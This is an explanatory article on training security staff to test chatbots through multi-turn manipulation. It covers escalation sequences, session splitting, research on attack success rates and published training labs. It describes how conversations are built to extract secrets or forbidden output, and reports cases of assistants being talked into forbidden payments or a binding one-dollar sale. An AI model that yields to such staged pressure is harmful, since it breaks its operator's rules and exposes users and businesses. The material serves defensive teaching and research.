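# Training staff to test language model applications with multi-turn manipulation

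## What are these exercises, and what must a reader know first?

Training in multi-turn manipulation is security training in which staff practise talking a chatbot or assistant out of its rules over a conversation. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so a multi-turn attempt runs over several messages. Most participants are security staff and software engineers, and some are reviewers, who read suspicious conversations after the fact. Participants work with permission, usually against a practice system. The aim is to find weaknesses in a product before outsiders do, and to recognise the same manipulation in real users' messages.

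The target of such an attempt is a language model application. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The application is the whole product that a company builds around the model: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before anything the user writes), the conversation history, any filters, and any connected tools, such as a search engine or an order database. The same model can be used in very different products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where a failure would do far more harm.

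The running example is an invented chat assistant on a public library's website. Its system prompt tells it to answer questions about opening hours and loans, and never to name the mystery guest at next month's reading. A trainee has to get the assistant to reveal the name, which would harm nobody.

### How an application handles a conversation

A language model does not remember the earlier turns of a chat, although it seems to the user that it does. Each time the user sends a message, the application sends the model one long text containing the system prompt, all earlier messages and replies, and the new message. The model processes all of this text to produce a reply, which becomes part of the text for the next turn. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for developers, describes each turn this way. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent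 and stateless". OpenAI can store a conversation so that developers don't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier text as input.

Anthropic's *Working with messages* gives a short example in which the user greets the model, the model returns the greeting, and the user asks for a description of language models. To get an answer, the developer sends all three messages, because the model has no other record of the conversation. The developer may also write earlier replies by hand instead of using the model's own.

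Suppose a visitor to the library's assistant asks about last year's guests, then proposes a guessing game about authors, and the assistant agrees to play. When the visitor's third message arrives, the model's input contains both the rule about the mystery guest and the assistant's agreement to play, and both affect the next reply. A manipulation sequence is a planned series of turns that exploits this effect. Each turn adds something to the history, and the trainee hopes the accumulated history will lead to an output that the rules forbid.

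A model can process only a limited amount of conversation history at once. Anthropic's larger models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the company warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text gets longer. When a conversation nears the limit, the application may replace the older turns with a summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns. A reviewer reading the complete log of a very long conversation may therefore see turns that were no longer in the model's input when it produced its later replies.

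### Terms that recur

An objective is the forbidden output or action that an instructor tells the trainee to obtain; in the library, it is the guest's name. A session is one continuous conversation whose history the model receives, such as a customer's chat on a shop's website, from the greeting until the customer opens a new chat. If the new chat starts with an empty history, the customer loses any progress made in the old one.

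A guardrail is a filter or monitor outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or whole conversations. A bank might use one to block any reply that contains a full card number. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, a unit in the company's online training, recommends classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to flag harmful content and limit "conversational drift". Because a guardrail is outside the model, it may still block a reply that someone has persuaded the model to give. For example, the library could block every reply that contains the guest's name, regardless of any game the assistant has agreed to play.

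A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training or its operator forbids, as when a pupil persuades a homework helper that may only give hints to write the whole essay. In a prompt injection, instructions in the user's input or in outside content displace the operator's instructions. For example, a hidden line in a recipe page makes a shopping assistant recommend one brand of flour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox, and the summary then includes a malicious link. The attack works because the operator's instructions and the data to be processed both reach the model as text, and models often fail to tell them apart.

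Writers disagree about how much jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as "two distinct techniques", either of which can aid the other. Practitioners use the terms more loosely. One case study by Bullwinkel and colleagues has "jailbreaking" in its title but classifies the technique as prompt injection. It helps to think of a jailbreak as a result and prompt injection as one way to achieve it. When a trainee is the user and does all the persuading by message, both terms often apply.

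### Four activities that share a name

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs play the adversary. The term covers at least four activities, which are easiest to tell apart by what each one produces.

A training exercise is meant to make the trainee more skilled. Nobody needs its findings, so the target can be a toy application with old weaknesses, and the instructor may know every solution beforehand.

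An assessment produces a report on a system. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 of these operations, covering over 100 products. The team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. It tests both bare models and finished applications, and it plays both attackers and ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. It also has to repeat its tests. Microsoft explains that the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and that a change to the system prompt means testing again. A trainee finishes the task by getting the library assistant to name the guest once, whereas an assessor would also want to know how often it happens.

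A prize competition produces winners and a large stock of attacks. The best-known current example is the Arena run by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that a redesigned Arena opened on 20 October with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November. The contest concerned indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will come across during a task. This differs from manipulating a chatbot through conversation, and the change was deliberate. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that most applications were chatbots when the first Arena opened in September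 2024, and that clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and the applications are now agents that act on a user's behalf.

In an automated test, a program sends prompts to the target, often in large numbers, and software scores the replies to produce measurements. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool for such tests, when it had too many products to test entirely by hand.

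These activities overlap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models do on the company's safety tests, draws its attacks from 19 Arena competitions and reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The new Arena also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, and it issues training certificates, so for a newcomer it works partly as a course. The difference between a contest and a course still matters when someone quotes a result. A high contest score is evidence about the contestant and the target on that day, but showing that a course improved anyone's skill requires separate evidence.

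### From war games to training courses

The practice began in military war-gaming, where a "red team" had to think like the enemy and find the weaknesses in a plan. It then moved into computer security, where red teams simulate break-ins. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* and argue that, because of it, people who test language models still tend to picture harm as the work of a hostile actor and pay less attention to what goes wrong for ordinary users. Microsoft's testing of benign use is a partial exception.

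Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. The team first looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. Work on language models grew quickly from 2022. That year, Anthropic released a dataset of roughly 38,000 red-teaming attempts by crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks), and OpenAI released ChatGPT near the end of the year. Public events followed in 2023, when visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas could try to make chatbots from several companies misbehave.

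Formal courses came a little later. Microsoft listed a hands-on training called "AI Red Teaming in Practice" for 3 to 6 August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez of Microsoft's AI red team taught it, and the company has since made the practice labs public. Microsoft adapted the curriculum from programmes for its own other red teams, according to NDC Conferences' *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, a listing for a later run. Conversation was only part of the syllabus. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* describes a course that goes beyond prompt injection to include conventional software flaws and harmful content.

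By 2026, security-training companies were selling their own courses. One was SpecterOps, known for BloodHound, a tool that maps how an intruder could move through a company's accounts. In July, its next planned course was on language models (Chiles, 2026, *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy*). Schroeder (2026), in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*, announced the course on 30 September. It was made in partnership with OpenAI and has eight hours of material with hands-on labs. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, lists its main areas as building and evaluating language model systems, attacking them with methods such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and using AI in defensive work such as threat modelling and reverse engineering. Participants get 30 days of access to the material and a separate 30 days with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.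 Eight hours cannot leave much time for any one skill, and Lagonsin's description does not mention multi-turn work separately.

### Who takes the courses, and why

The main audience is security staff, who know how to attack a network and whose employers now ask them to take responsibility for chatbots too. Andrew Chiles, the SpecterOps vice president in charge of the training, told Lagonsin that the gap between using AI and understanding it "can create security blind spots". *SEC411*, a course for security professionals from SANS, another large training company, includes more than 14 hours of teaching and three labs, and requires no earlier experience with AI.

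Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101*, a standalone series of ten video episodes, is for security professionals who need to learn AI-specific attacks, engineers who should build security testing into their development work, architects who design the systems, and business leaders. One episode teaches multi-turn attacks, and another shows how to automate them.

Regulation is another selling point. The NDC listing told prospective students that red teaming had become mandatory for foundation models and high-risk applications, citing the European Union's AI Act and a White House executive order. This was presumably the October 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it no longer supports the claim.

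Fredrikson thinks ordinary staff can learn this. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. He also said that the new agent scenarios require much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. He runs a company that depends on recruiting such people. The lawyer's success shows that talent can turn up outside technical fields, but it doesn't show that a course can produce it.

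### How many researchers work on several turns

One interview study suggests that most red-teaming research has dealt with single messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming language models. Nineteen worked on single-turn prompts. The other three described multi-turn work: one studied how a model comes to contradict itself across a dialogue, one collected real users' attempts to "tame" a social chatbot, and one studied red teaming over whole conversations. These numbers may slightly understate multi-turn work, because another interviewee mentioned a paper on conversational red teaming from his own group. He thought that some applications are hard to break in the first turn and much easier later on.

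Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and only three came from industry. The recruiters found them through public datasets and code, and left out projects on security exploits. The count therefore covers research that trainers can borrow from, not how companies divide the hours of their own courses.

The imbalance probably exists because single prompts are easier to reuse. A researcher can send the same prompt to fifty models and compare the answers, but in a conversation, a sensible second message depends on the reply to the first. Ten of the interviewees reused existing datasets, some of them to compare their results fairly with earlier work, and this kind of reuse keeps a field on the format it started with. Someone designing a multi-turn exercise therefore has far less published material to draw on than the volume of red-teaming research would suggest.

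## How does manipulation over several turns work, and does it beat repeated single attempts?

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organizes existing research), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) base their account of multi-turn jailbreaks on how each message depends on the previous reply. They collected 45 published methods in a search that ran until August 2026. They describe all of them as one loop with three roles: an adversary, a target model and a judge.

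Each turn, the adversary chooses or revises a strategy based on the conversation so far, then writes a message to carry it out. The model replies, and the judge scores the result against the objective. If the score is high enough, the attempt succeeds. Otherwise, the adversary takes another turn, until it reaches the turn budget (the maximum number of turns allowed).

Each turn t adds a message qₜ and its reply rₜ to the conversation history Hₜ, so Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. The attempt succeeds if the judge's score sₜ reaches a threshold τ at any turn t up to the budget N. With a budget of ten turns, an adversary gets up to ten scored replies and needs only one to reach the threshold.

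The adversary can be a person, another language model or a fixed script. A script skips the strategy step because it sends the same messages in the same order whatever the model replies. Several of the experiments below use scripts, so they test the effect of a prepared conversation but not an adversary's skill at adapting to the model's replies.

### Five turns with a bookshop assistant

In an invented example, a bookshop's chat assistant helps customers find books and staff place their own orders. Its system prompt contains the staff discount code and a rule never to reveal it. A trainee tries to obtain the code with a planned sequence of five turns.

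1. The opening is neutral. The trainee asks for help choosing a novel, and the assistant recommends one. The history now contains an ordinary, helpful exchange.
2. The trainee moves to a related topic and asks what discounts customers can get. The assistant lists them, which makes discounts a normal subject in this conversation.
3. The trainee seeks a partial disclosure by asking about the staff discount in general terms. The assistant explains that the code changes every season. It has not given the code away, but the history now contains a fact about it in the assistant's own words.
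4. The trainee appeals to those words and treats the subject as already open. If the assistant goes along with this, the history contains its agreement too.
5. The trainee makes the final request and asks for the code. The model's input now contains one rule against answering and four friendly exchanges leading up to the question.

The assistant may refuse at any point, which sends the trainee back to the strategy step.

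### Four ways of organising intent

Li and colleagues sort the methods by where the adversary puts the forbidden intent. The bookshop sequence is an example of dialogue escalation, where the intent lies in the content and order of the messages and each message makes the next look more reasonable.

In strategy refinement, the adversary keeps the same objective but changes the approach. If the assistant refuses to discuss staff discounts, the trainee might drop the subject and return to it later by asking about gift vouchers. Some methods follow a schedule written in advance, some use a numerical score to choose the next step, and some have a second language model read the replies and plan the next step.

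Trajectory branching means running several conversations towards the same objective and using what happens in one to steer the others. The trainee might open three chats with the bookshop, abandon two that are going badly and continue from the most promising reply in the third. Li and colleagues count this as branching only if information passes between the conversations.

Session splitting divides the objective across separate chats. If the code consists of a season and a number, the trainee could ask about the season in one chat and the number in another, then combine the answers outside both chats. Criminals already use this method. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs from attackers' own machines, and Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that splitting tasks across sessions was one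 of the ways these attackers got past safeguards.

A single method can combine several of these, and the boundaries are not always obvious. Two reviewers working independently gave the same labels to 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion. The classification also determines defenders' observation scope, which is how much they have to see at once (one turn, one session or several linked sessions) to notice the intent.

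### The evidence that organisation matters

A longer conversation contains more text and gives the adversary more chances, so a high success rate over several turns does not show that the planning helped. For escalation and refinement, Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of planning from the effects of more text and more chances. They analysed branching and splitting without running experiments, because they found no implementations suitable for controlled tests.

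Their first experiment used a method named after the foot-in-the-door technique in sales, which starts with a small request and works up to a large one. They compared it with a single direct request and with persistence, in which the adversary slightly reworded the same request after each refusal. The persistent conversations were about as long as the escalating ones.

| Target model | One direct request | Persistence | Gradual escalation |
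|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence raised the success rate of a direct request by only two to six percentage points, while escalation beat persistence by 35 to 59 points. The length of the conversation can't explain this large difference. But the persistent adversary stayed in one conversation, so every new attempt reached the model along with its earlier refusals. Someone who opens a fresh chat for each attempt leaves those refusals behind. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether escalation beats the same number of attempts in fresh chats.

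In the second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the order of the questions that preceded a forbidden request. They took questions already graded by how harmful they were and put them to seven models in three arrangements, each with the same number of turns: rising from mild to severe, mild throughout, or in mixed order. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate was 89% with the rising order, 77% with mild questions and 60% with mixed order. On Llama-3, the rates were 82%, 46% and 48% respectively.

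The paper describes the rising order as the strongest on every model, which slightly overstates the result. It tied with mild repetition on two models and with mixed order on a third, and on Qwen2 all three arrangements reached at least 94%. The order mattered a lot for some models, but for others almost any run of preliminary questions was enough. All seven models are older, and most are small.

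A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that adapting to the target's replies helps. They tested three versions of one attack system, with the same turn budget and number of retries. The first followed a fixed plan, the second adjusted its choices to feedback, and the third used language models to plan and revise its approach. Success rates rose with each version on all four targets, from 77% to 81% to 98% on DeepSeek-V3, and from 27% to 34% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest of the four. The more adaptive versions also had more planning resources, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

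Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, built 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct forbidden requests, and compared them with single messages aimed at the same requests. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages had done worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

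This comparison shows that models which resist one set of single messages can still fail in conversation, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the turns. A different program wrote the single messages, so the gap partly reflects which program was the better writer. The conversations were also included in the collection because they had succeeded against a panel of models, whereas Song and colleagues generated the single messages specially for the comparison. Finally, picking out the categories where single messages did worst tends to exaggerate the gap, since some of those low scores will have been bad luck.

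### The case that extra turns are extra tries

The conversation may be unnecessary once someone knows what to put in it. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed successful human conversations into single messages. On older models, these messages could match the conversations or beat them by up to 17.5 points. However, one of the paper's scores takes the best of three versions, so it includes extra tries.

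If one message can carry the same content, the step-by-step commitment in the bookshop example may matter less than it seems. But professional testers had found that content by talking to models, so a conversation can be a good way to search for a weakness even when the result fits into one message.

The other objection is that many comparisons give a multi-turn attack several chances to succeed but a single message only one. *TRACE* (2026), a study of defences, counts a multi-turn attack as successful if any of its turns succeeds, so a five-turn conversation gets up to five chances. The rule makes sense for a defender, because one harmful reply is already a failure.

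*AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success within five turns, compared with 35% for single-turn attempts, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and adaptation. Repetition alone could in principle produce the whole difference. If an adversary makes five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time.

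In practice, repetition would probably succeed somewhat less often than a formula assuming independent attempts predicts, because some objectives are easy and others fail however often one tries. Song and colleagues ran the conversations in their collection repeatedly. On a small DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 26.6% succeeded on one trial. If trials were independent, about 79% would succeed within five. The measured figure was 66.5% after five trials and 77.9% after ten. Repetition still more than doubled the success rate, with no change in the content or number of turns.

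Some of the evidence from Li and colleagues also suggests that extra tries contribute to success. They took a method that pursues one objective through several alternative conversations and varied the number of alternatives. More alternatives meant more success, but the gains levelled off. They attribute the gains mainly to a higher chance of finding a conversation that works. Removing the step-by-step build-up within each conversation reduced success more than cutting the number of alternatives did, so the number of tries doesn't fully explain these results either.

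A fair test gives multi-turn and single-turn methods the same number of messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close. It gives each multi-turn method one attempt of at most five turns, and gives the single-turn methods roughly the same number of calls to the target. One of the single-turn methods revises its message after each failure and sends it in a new conversation, without the earlier attempts. Li and colleagues' persistence test lacks this condition.

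### Separating the message from the search

Suppose two trainees try the bookshop assistant and only one gets the code. She may have written better messages, or made better decisions about when to press on, retry, start again or give up. Or she may have sent forty messages when her colleague sent eight. An overall success rate doesn't show which of these made the difference, and published attack methods differ in all three ways at once.

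Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five published methods from interchangeable parts, which lets them change one part while holding the others constant. The parts are the general strategy, the writing of each message, the repair of failed messages, the control policy (whether to continue, retry, restart or stop) and the judge. A separate search budget limits turns, retries and total messages.

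They first varied the budget, running each method once with its original settings and up to 50 interactions, and once with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, one method fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and another from 56.6% to 31.8%, while a third stayed at about 24%. Some of the highest figures therefore partly reflected how long the program could keep searching.

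The judge mattered even more for some methods. When Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if three judges agreed, the foot-in-the-door method's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Li and colleagues used the same general method in their first experiment, where it reached 71% on GPT-4o. Their finding that escalation beats persistence may well hold under a stricter judge, but the size of the gap is much less certain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the small budget and all three judges, the best of the five methods reached 25.2% on GPT-5 and 67.3% on GPT-4o.

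Zhang and colleagues then replaced, one at a time, the parts of the method that had done best overall under these conditions. Changing how it wrote messages lowered success the most, while changing message repair or the control policy had moderate effects. The two strongest methods both write each message after seeing the previous reply, which the researchers suggest may be why these methods did best. Repeating a single strategy with some randomness in the wording eventually worked about as well as going through a prepared set of different strategies.

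These results help explain why some conversations work better than others, but they do not show whether conversation beats repeated single messages, because all five methods are multi-turn.

### How exposed current models are

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, September 2026), which tests the newest models in this literature, uses attempts from a public contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attempts against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attempt ran once with only the participant's last message and once with the full sequence of messages. An attempt succeeded if money moved to a forbidden recipient, so no judge had to interpret a reply.

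At the three levels of the contest that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made a forbidden payment in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. Ten of these came from last messages alone and 130 from full sequences. Most of the difference comes from a single family of attacks, which accounts for 112 of the 130. Without that family, last messages alone produced 9 forbidden payments and full sequences produced 18, each in more than 35,000 runs. The failures were also concentrated among a few people, and one contest session produced 67 of the 140.

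The low rate is encouraging, but it probably understates how often a live adversary could succeed. The participants wrote nearly all the messages in March for a different agent, and the replay sent them in the original order regardless of what the new model answered. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments, but they might have if someone had been adapting the messages to their replies. Uchibeke also works for the company behind the authorisation check that the study evaluates. With that check running outside the model, none of 69,297 runs ended in a forbidden payment.

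Adaptive attackers do much better on requests for harmful text. *SEMA-Auto* (October 2026) reports that two programs trained to attack over several turns had average success rates of 45.8% and 59.6% against four frontier models. The study's targets include GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The 88% in that article's headline appears to be the top figure from an earlier Cisco report, not a success rate for this test.

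The earlier report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), covers 15 models that are available only through their makers. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% with multi-turn attacks. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. Cisco had already found a similar pattern in models with downloadable weights, with a two- to tenfold increase over single-turn rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

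Three Amazon models were less vulnerable over several turns than to single prompts, Nova Lite by 34.74 points. More chances alone could hardly have lowered the success rate, so the two tests must differ in content as well as length, and the increases for the other models may not be due to the extra turns alone. Changing one setting also made as much difference as switching tests did for many models. The multi-turn success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% without its reasoning mode and 43.47% with it. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so none of these figures is the failure rate of an actual application.

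The sources from the second half of 2026 show that people and programs can still get recent models to break their rules. How often they succeed depends heavily on what they ask for and whether they can adapt, so a 0.2% success rate for scripted payment fraud and a rate near 60% for harmful text can both be accurate.

### What the dispute means for teaching

An instructor can reasonably teach that organised conversations find weaknesses that a blunt request misses. The experiments by Li and colleagues support this, despite their older models and the doubts about judging. There is little support for teaching that making a conversation longer is enough to make it more effective.

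Trainees can see the difference by testing the bookshop assistant. Before trying the five-turn sequence, they ask for the code directly in five fresh chats. If the assistant reveals it in the fourth, a later success with the sequence is little evidence of their skill at persuasion. Both approaches should have the same message limit, with failed attempts counted towards it. Otherwise a trainee who kept restarting until something worked may believe that the final conversation was especially clever.

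Repetition is also worth teaching. It takes little effort, real users do it without training, and an application that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth has a weakness worth reporting. Trainees would be poor at finding that weakness if their course rewarded only elaborate conversations.

The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest spending more of the conversational training on writing the next message than on memorising named strategies. One useful drill would be to stop the bookshop conversation after the third reply and have each trainee write a fourth message in response. However, the adversaries in those experiments were programs, so it is only a plausible guess that the same priorities suit people.

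Trainees also need to be wary of feeling that they are getting closer. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) reports that the gains from earlier attack methods often levelled off early in a conversation, and that a score of apparent progress predicted success only weakly, and no better than chance on one set of tasks. The bookshop assistant may explain that the code changes every season and then refuse everything else. A trainee with six messages left has to decide whether to keep pressing in that chat or open a new one, and a friendly third reply is weak evidence that pressing on will work.

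## How is a training exercise built?

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* is a good example to examine because Microsoft has published the applications, the task list and much of the software behind its Black Hat classes. The labs contain twelve challenges. In most of them, the trainee chats with a small assistant and tries to make it produce a forbidden output. In the three on indirect prompt injection, the trainee edits a mock web page that the assistant then reads.

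| Labs | Objective | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 7 | Contents of a password file | Easy, medium |
| 2, 8 | Secret word in the system prompt | Easy, medium |
| 3, 9, 10 | Petrol-bomb instructions, over several turns | Easy with filters off; medium and hard with guardrails on |
| 4 | Instructions for making a toxin, over several turns | Easy, filters off |
| 5 | Profanity about inflation, over several turns | Easy, filters off |
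| 6, 11, 12 | Misleading the assistant through a web page | Easy, medium, hard |

Four of the six objectives appear again at a higher level, where trainees face a harder version of a task they have already solved. All five multi-turn labs require Crescendo, a published form of the dialogue escalation in the bookshop example.

### Swearing about inflation

In Lab 5, the trainee has to get the assistant to swear about inflation. The trainee might start with an ordinary question about rising prices, then ask how shoppers feel about them. The trainee could then ask the assistant to express those feelings in a more casual voice and build on that text until it swears. The turns serve the same purposes as in the bookshop, but here the trainee can watch the tone change gradually instead of only seeing whether a discount code appears.

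Getting the assistant to swear is a harmless objective, and an instructor can show the whole conversation on a screen. Anyone can tell whether the assistant swore, while a reviewer would need to know some chemistry to judge whether weapon instructions were accurate. The drawback is that some models will swear if a user simply asks, so the trainee should start with direct requests in fresh chats, as in the bookshop example.

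Microsoft disables the safety filters in Labs 3 to 5, so only the model can refuse. When an attempt fails, the trainee can read the refusal and adjust her next message. With filters on, she may not know whether the model or a filter stopped her. Labs 9 and 10 repeat the objective of Lab 3 with guardrails in place, and a trainee can replay the conversation that worked before to see where it now fails.

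The profanity lab has no version with guardrails, so anyone who wants to practise multi-turn manipulation against them has to ask for petrol-bomb instructions, unless the organiser edits the file that defines the challenges.

Each challenge runs in its own copy of the chat application, so the settings of one challenge cannot affect another. The organizer must therefore keep twelve applications running and pay for a model for them to use. For its original classes, Microsoft also wrote a program that spread the trainees' messages over several connections to the model, because a full class could exceed the limit on a single connection.

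Organisers now supply the model themselves (Microsoft gives GPT-4o as an example), so a lab's difficulty depends partly on which model they choose. An "easy" lab may be very hard with one of the strongest current models, so organisers should try every challenge before the class does.

The original course had a scoreboard and a separate tool that reviewers used to read trainees' conversations, score them and write feedback. The public version leaves out both by default. Its home page lists the challenges without tracking progress, and people working alone decide for themselves whether they have succeeded. That works when the goal is to get a password, but when a conversation only half works, there is no reviewer to point to the message where it went wrong. Reading every conversation in a large class, however, takes a lot of staff time.

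### How the videos prepare for the labs

The ten-episode course *AI Red Teaming 101* teaches the techniques needed for the labs. Microsoft took its content from the introductory part of the training it gives at conferences and to its staff and customers. The first two episodes explain red teaming and how language models work. The next three cover direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and single-turn attacks, and episode 6 covers multi-turn attacks.

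By then, viewers have already seen a short manipulation sequence in Episode 3, which covers a car dealer's chatbot in 2023. A user first got the chatbot to accept a rule that it would agree with whatever he said, and then asked to buy a new SUV for one dollar. Because the rule was already in the conversation history, the chatbot agreed and called the offer legally binding. It was not connected to a payment system, so the dealer lost no money on the sale, but screenshots spread and the dealer shut the chatbot down.

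In Episode 4, Gary Lopez demonstrates Lab 6. He first runs the lab unchanged, and the assistant correctly summarises a page with a spaghetti recipe. He then adds an instruction to the page, and the assistant writes a poem in Spanish instead. Starting the multi-turn labs with an unchanged run is also a good idea, since it shows what the application does when nobody is manipulating it.

Microsoft covers defences in episode 7, directly after multi-turn attacks, which suits trainees who are about to face the guardrails in Labs 9 and 10. The last three episodes cover automation. The labs come with a program that solves the profanity lab and also works on the other multi-turn labs if the user changes the objective.

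The episodes are modular, so a viewer can skip to episode 6. An experienced tester might reasonably do this, but a beginner would see long conversations before learning why the application sends the model its whole history.

### A government exercise for invited specialists

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to try to extract data from chatbots. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a group that included AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists. To give them a shared grounding, the organisers began with hands-on training in attack methods and in how the applications were built. Participants then practised on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which the defences get stronger with each level.

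The main event lasted three hours and used a capture-the-flag format. A flag is a secret string hidden in an application, and submitting it proves that the participant got in. The event had seven simulated applications, each with one version in English and one in a language of the participant's country. Everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved all fourteen.

In one of the easy tasks, an AI assistant ran a vending machine. The customer had 50 cents, too little for a drink, and had to persuade the assistant to sell one anyway. One participant succeeded by announcing a discount. The objective was harmless, but the skill is relevant to real products because the participant used a false claim to get the assistant to complete a purchase.

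IMDA's harder tasks required different skills. One involved a flaw in the way an application ran code, and another required instructions hidden in an image. A participant who did well on the vending machine task and badly on later ones may be a good persuader who has never had to break out of a software container. Microsoft mostly keeps the same objective when it makes a lab harder, which shows progress more clearly in a course on conversation.

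Fewer participants also finish when the difficulty rises steeply. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that in a contest with more than 200 players, the share of active players who completed a task fell from about 98% on the introductory one to about 34% on the final multi-step scenario. A contest organiser may want that spread to find a winner, but in a class it would mean that about two thirds of the people don't complete the last exercise.

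### Toy targets and working products

A toy application can fail without consequences, and the instructor can plan the lesson around a known weakness, though that weakness may be unrealistic. IMDA's simplest application, BabyGPT, had no meaningful safeguards, and its system prompt told the model that it could trust the user completely. IMDA nevertheless concludes from the challenge that deployed applications can be relatively easy targets. The results show that people can exploit weak set-ups with simple messages, but not how many real products are set up so badly.

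In November 2024, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston ran a two-hour exercise on its own working chatbot, with the usual filters and logging switched on. In it, 42 staff and outside experts tried to get the chatbot to reproduce copyrighted text. *Red Teaming for Generative AI* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) documents 156 attempts. The testers obtained short passages from novels in 23% of the attempts on books, but got nothing verbatim from news or scientific articles.

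Some testers began by talking about feelings of insignificance, moved on to a related idea in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and eventually got a sentence very close to one in the book. Wen and colleagues report that building up context this way worked better than asking directly, but they do not give separate success rates for the two approaches.

Testing the hospital's real chatbot led to a change in its system prompt, which since January 2025 has included an instruction to avoid copyright infringement. Wen and colleagues call this a first step. But the testers were deliberately breaking the hospital's rules on using AI, so a committee headed by the general counsel and the chief information officer had to grant an exemption limited to the event. A company that wants to train new staff every month would probably find a toy chatbot easier to use.

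A third arrangement is to ask product owners to volunteer their products for testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at a security conference in October 2024, where four owners submitted office software. The organisers had an undisclosed US government partner and supplied a dedicated interface for the tests. Participants worked on realistic products without touching anyone's live accounts, but the organisers could choose only from what the owners offered.

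### Harmless and harmful objectives

The participants at that conference came from an earlier online exercise run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers, a travel assistant give wrong or nonsensical plans, and a meal planner give harmful food advice. An exercise with objectives like the first two can admit almost anyone, because participants who succeed gain nothing dangerous.

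Harmless objectives, such as getting a model to reveal the end of a film, make an exercise less realistic in one way. Developers train models much harder to refuse requests for weapons than to keep a film's ending secret, so in the spoiler task the trainee is mainly working against the operator's instructions. A course that uses only such objectives may lead people to overestimate how easily models can be manipulated.

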